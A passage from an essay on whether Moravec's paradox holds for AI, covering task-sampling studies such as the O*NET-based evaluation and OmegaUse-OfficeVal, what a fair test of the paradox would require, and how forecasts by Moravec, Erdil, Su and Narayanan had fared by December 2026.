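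*CogToM* (2026) shows how a fair comparison can become selective after the results are in. It plotted tests of reasoning about other people's minds, comparing how often two experts agreed on the answer with how often models were right. The two figures were close on most tests. In one corner of the plot were tests on which the experts agreed over 90% of the time while models scored only 30% to 80%, or even lower. *CogToM* said this corner showed Moravec's paradox. The corner does show some easy things that are hard for models, but it is not typical of the results as a whole.

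### Sampling tasks from real jobs

None of these comparisons solves the problem of which tasks to include, because researchers chose the puzzles or exams. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, came closer by starting from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They collected more than 12,000 examples of over 6,000 tasks, had 41 models attempt them, and asked people with experience of the work to rate the results. The raters judged that a manager would accept 60% of the answers without changes.

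The acceptance rate fell only slightly for tasks that take people longer. A tenfold increase in human time reduced a 60% rate by about 6.6 percentage points, a much gentler slope than METR found for software tasks. In about half of the occupation groups, the researchers detected no effect of task length. Time is only one part of difficulty, but if Moravec's paradox were a general law, one might have expected the rate to rise with human time.

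The study can't test Moravec's own claim, however, because the researchers left out purely physical work, and with it the sensorimotor skills. They also kept only tasks from the catalogue on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of a worker's time, which probably removed many desk tasks that machines do badly. The models only produced written answers for raters to judge, so nobody checked whether an agent could find the right files, follow the plan and deliver the work.

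*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) had people and agents produce complete pieces of office work. Tasks that took people longer got lower scores from both.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would sample tasks at random from a list that someone compiled without AI in mind. For paid work, researchers could use O*NET, as long as they kept the physical tasks. O*NET contains few household jobs and no tasks that are impossible for everyone, so a second list would have to cover errands, games and unsolved problems. Researchers would then report results for all four of Narayanan's groups, including the uninteresting ones.

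They would also have to decide in advance what "hard for people" means. An adult can crack an egg in a few seconds without thinking, but a one-year-old can't, and adults have been practising with their hands all their lives. The task is easy for an adult if difficulty is measured by time or by how hard it feels, but it may be harder than filling in a tax form if measured by years of practice. Moravec was mostly interested in how hard a task feels. The experiments above measured time, exam results, agreement between experts and length of question, which can give different answers for the same task.

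A test of the paradox would need to give machines and people the same instructions and tools, and use real robots for tasks such as plumbing. Some tasks would also have to be moderately difficult for both, since a test on which everyone scores 0% or 100% can't show a relationship. Wang and colleagues' reversal is a reason to publish the correlation within each kind of task as well as the overall one.

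A test at a single point in time would still not show that the paradox can predict anything. Researchers would need to record how hard people find a large number of tasks that machines now fail, then see which ones machines have learned two years later. They would also need to check whether human difficulty improves on predictions from simpler guides, such as how much text there is about a task, how easily a program can check it and how long it takes. If it doesn't, there would be no reason to use it for forecasting.

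### How the forecasts turned out

Nobody has run such an experiment, but several people made forecasts or claims definite enough to compare with what happened.

| Claim | Date | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec: cheap machines will match the brain's computing power in the 2020s | 1998 | Roughly right, by his own estimate of the brain |
| Common view: vision is among the hardest things for machines | Until about 2012 | Out of date for naming objects, still partly true for judging space |
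| Erdil: research and software before manual trades | December 2024 | Right so far for software, partly right for research |
| Su: computer use may be a long slog | 2025 | Too gloomy about short tasks, undecided about unattended work |
| Narayanan: open-ended reasoning is unsolved | January 2026 | Still true of replacing experts |

In 1998 Moravec estimated the brain's speed at 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for video games that went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, performs about 10¹⁴ simple arithmetic operations a second. These operations are not quite the same as Moravec's instructions, and at the top of Erdil's range the brain would be a hundred times faster than the card. The card also has only 32 gigabytes of memory, about one three-thousandth of the 100 terabytes that Erdil estimated for the brain. Even so, Moravec's 1998 forecast came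 close. His 1984 forecast that cheap computing would close the gap in seeing and moving within twenty years did much worse, since machines were better at conversation than at handling a frying pan by the time the computing power was cheap.

Vision was the standard example of a hard problem for decades. Su notes that programs could not describe photographs well until the 2010s, about fifty years after the Summer Vision Project. The turning point came in 2012 at the ImageNet contest, where programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network they had trained on two graphics cards made for games. It missed the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

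Anyone who relied on the paradox in 2011 would have expected vision to stay hard. Moravec's argument about computing power would have been a better guide, since the breakthrough in vision depended on faster machines. Narayanan points out that people have since stopped using vision as an example of the paradox. The same has happened with conversation. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell still listed "carrying on a conversation" among the hardest challenges for machines and translation among the easier ones. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later. If people drop each example once machines have mastered it, the paradox will always seem true.

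Progress in driving has been slower. Narayanan notes that Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and that such cars now carry passengers and are, in his view, already much safer than human drivers. Moravec was right that seeing and moving would take a long time, but the people who concluded that there was no need to prepare for them were wrong.

Erdil forecast that AI would take over the abstract parts of research, software engineering, much of art and parts of senior management before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. The record on software, especially the Bun port, supports this forecast, and robots are still unreliable at household tasks. But only the manual part of a trade has remained beyond AI's abilities. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, raters accepted 69.0% of the models' written work in installation, maintenance and repair,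 the highest share of any occupational group, and 49.8% in law, the lowest.

Research is harder to score. The strongest evidence is in mathematics, where GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the top tier of FrontierMath. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unpublished model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many included computer-checked proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so the full number is only the company's claim. Agents did worse at less clearly defined parts of research, such as designing new tests of AI systems.

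Erdil's successful prediction is only weak evidence for his theory. Explanations based on the amount of text, or on how easily a program can check the work, also predict faster progress in software than in plumbing. Anyone who had noticed in 2024 that models could already write code and that robots could not fit a pipe would have predicted the same. Novels and senior management would be a better test, because Erdil's theory predicts early progress there and the machine-checking explanation predicts delay.

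Su wrote that people might face a "long slog" with agents that partly work but fall short of real autonomy "for years to come". Agents have improved on short tasks much faster than that warning suggests, and they now complete most of the original OSWorld tasks. But the best agents still finish fewer than half of the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Little more than a year has passed since Su's prediction, so it is too early to judge it.

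People often fail at this work too. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, they scored above 50 on 21% of the office tasks and zero on 29%. No agent scored above 50 on more than 14% of the tasks or zero on fewer than 38%. People did better than the agents, but they also would have fallen short of Su's 95% standard for unattended work.

Narayanan was describing early 2026 when he said that AI can't yet reason well enough to replace experts in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research. He said that he could be wrong and that a breakthrough might come the next day. The GDPx results suggest the description still holds in law, but science is less clear. A proof that a computer can check belongs with chess and other closed domains, where Narayanan already expected AI to do well. Choosing which theorem is worth proving is closer to what he called unsolved, and OpenAI's manuscripts contain little about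 that.
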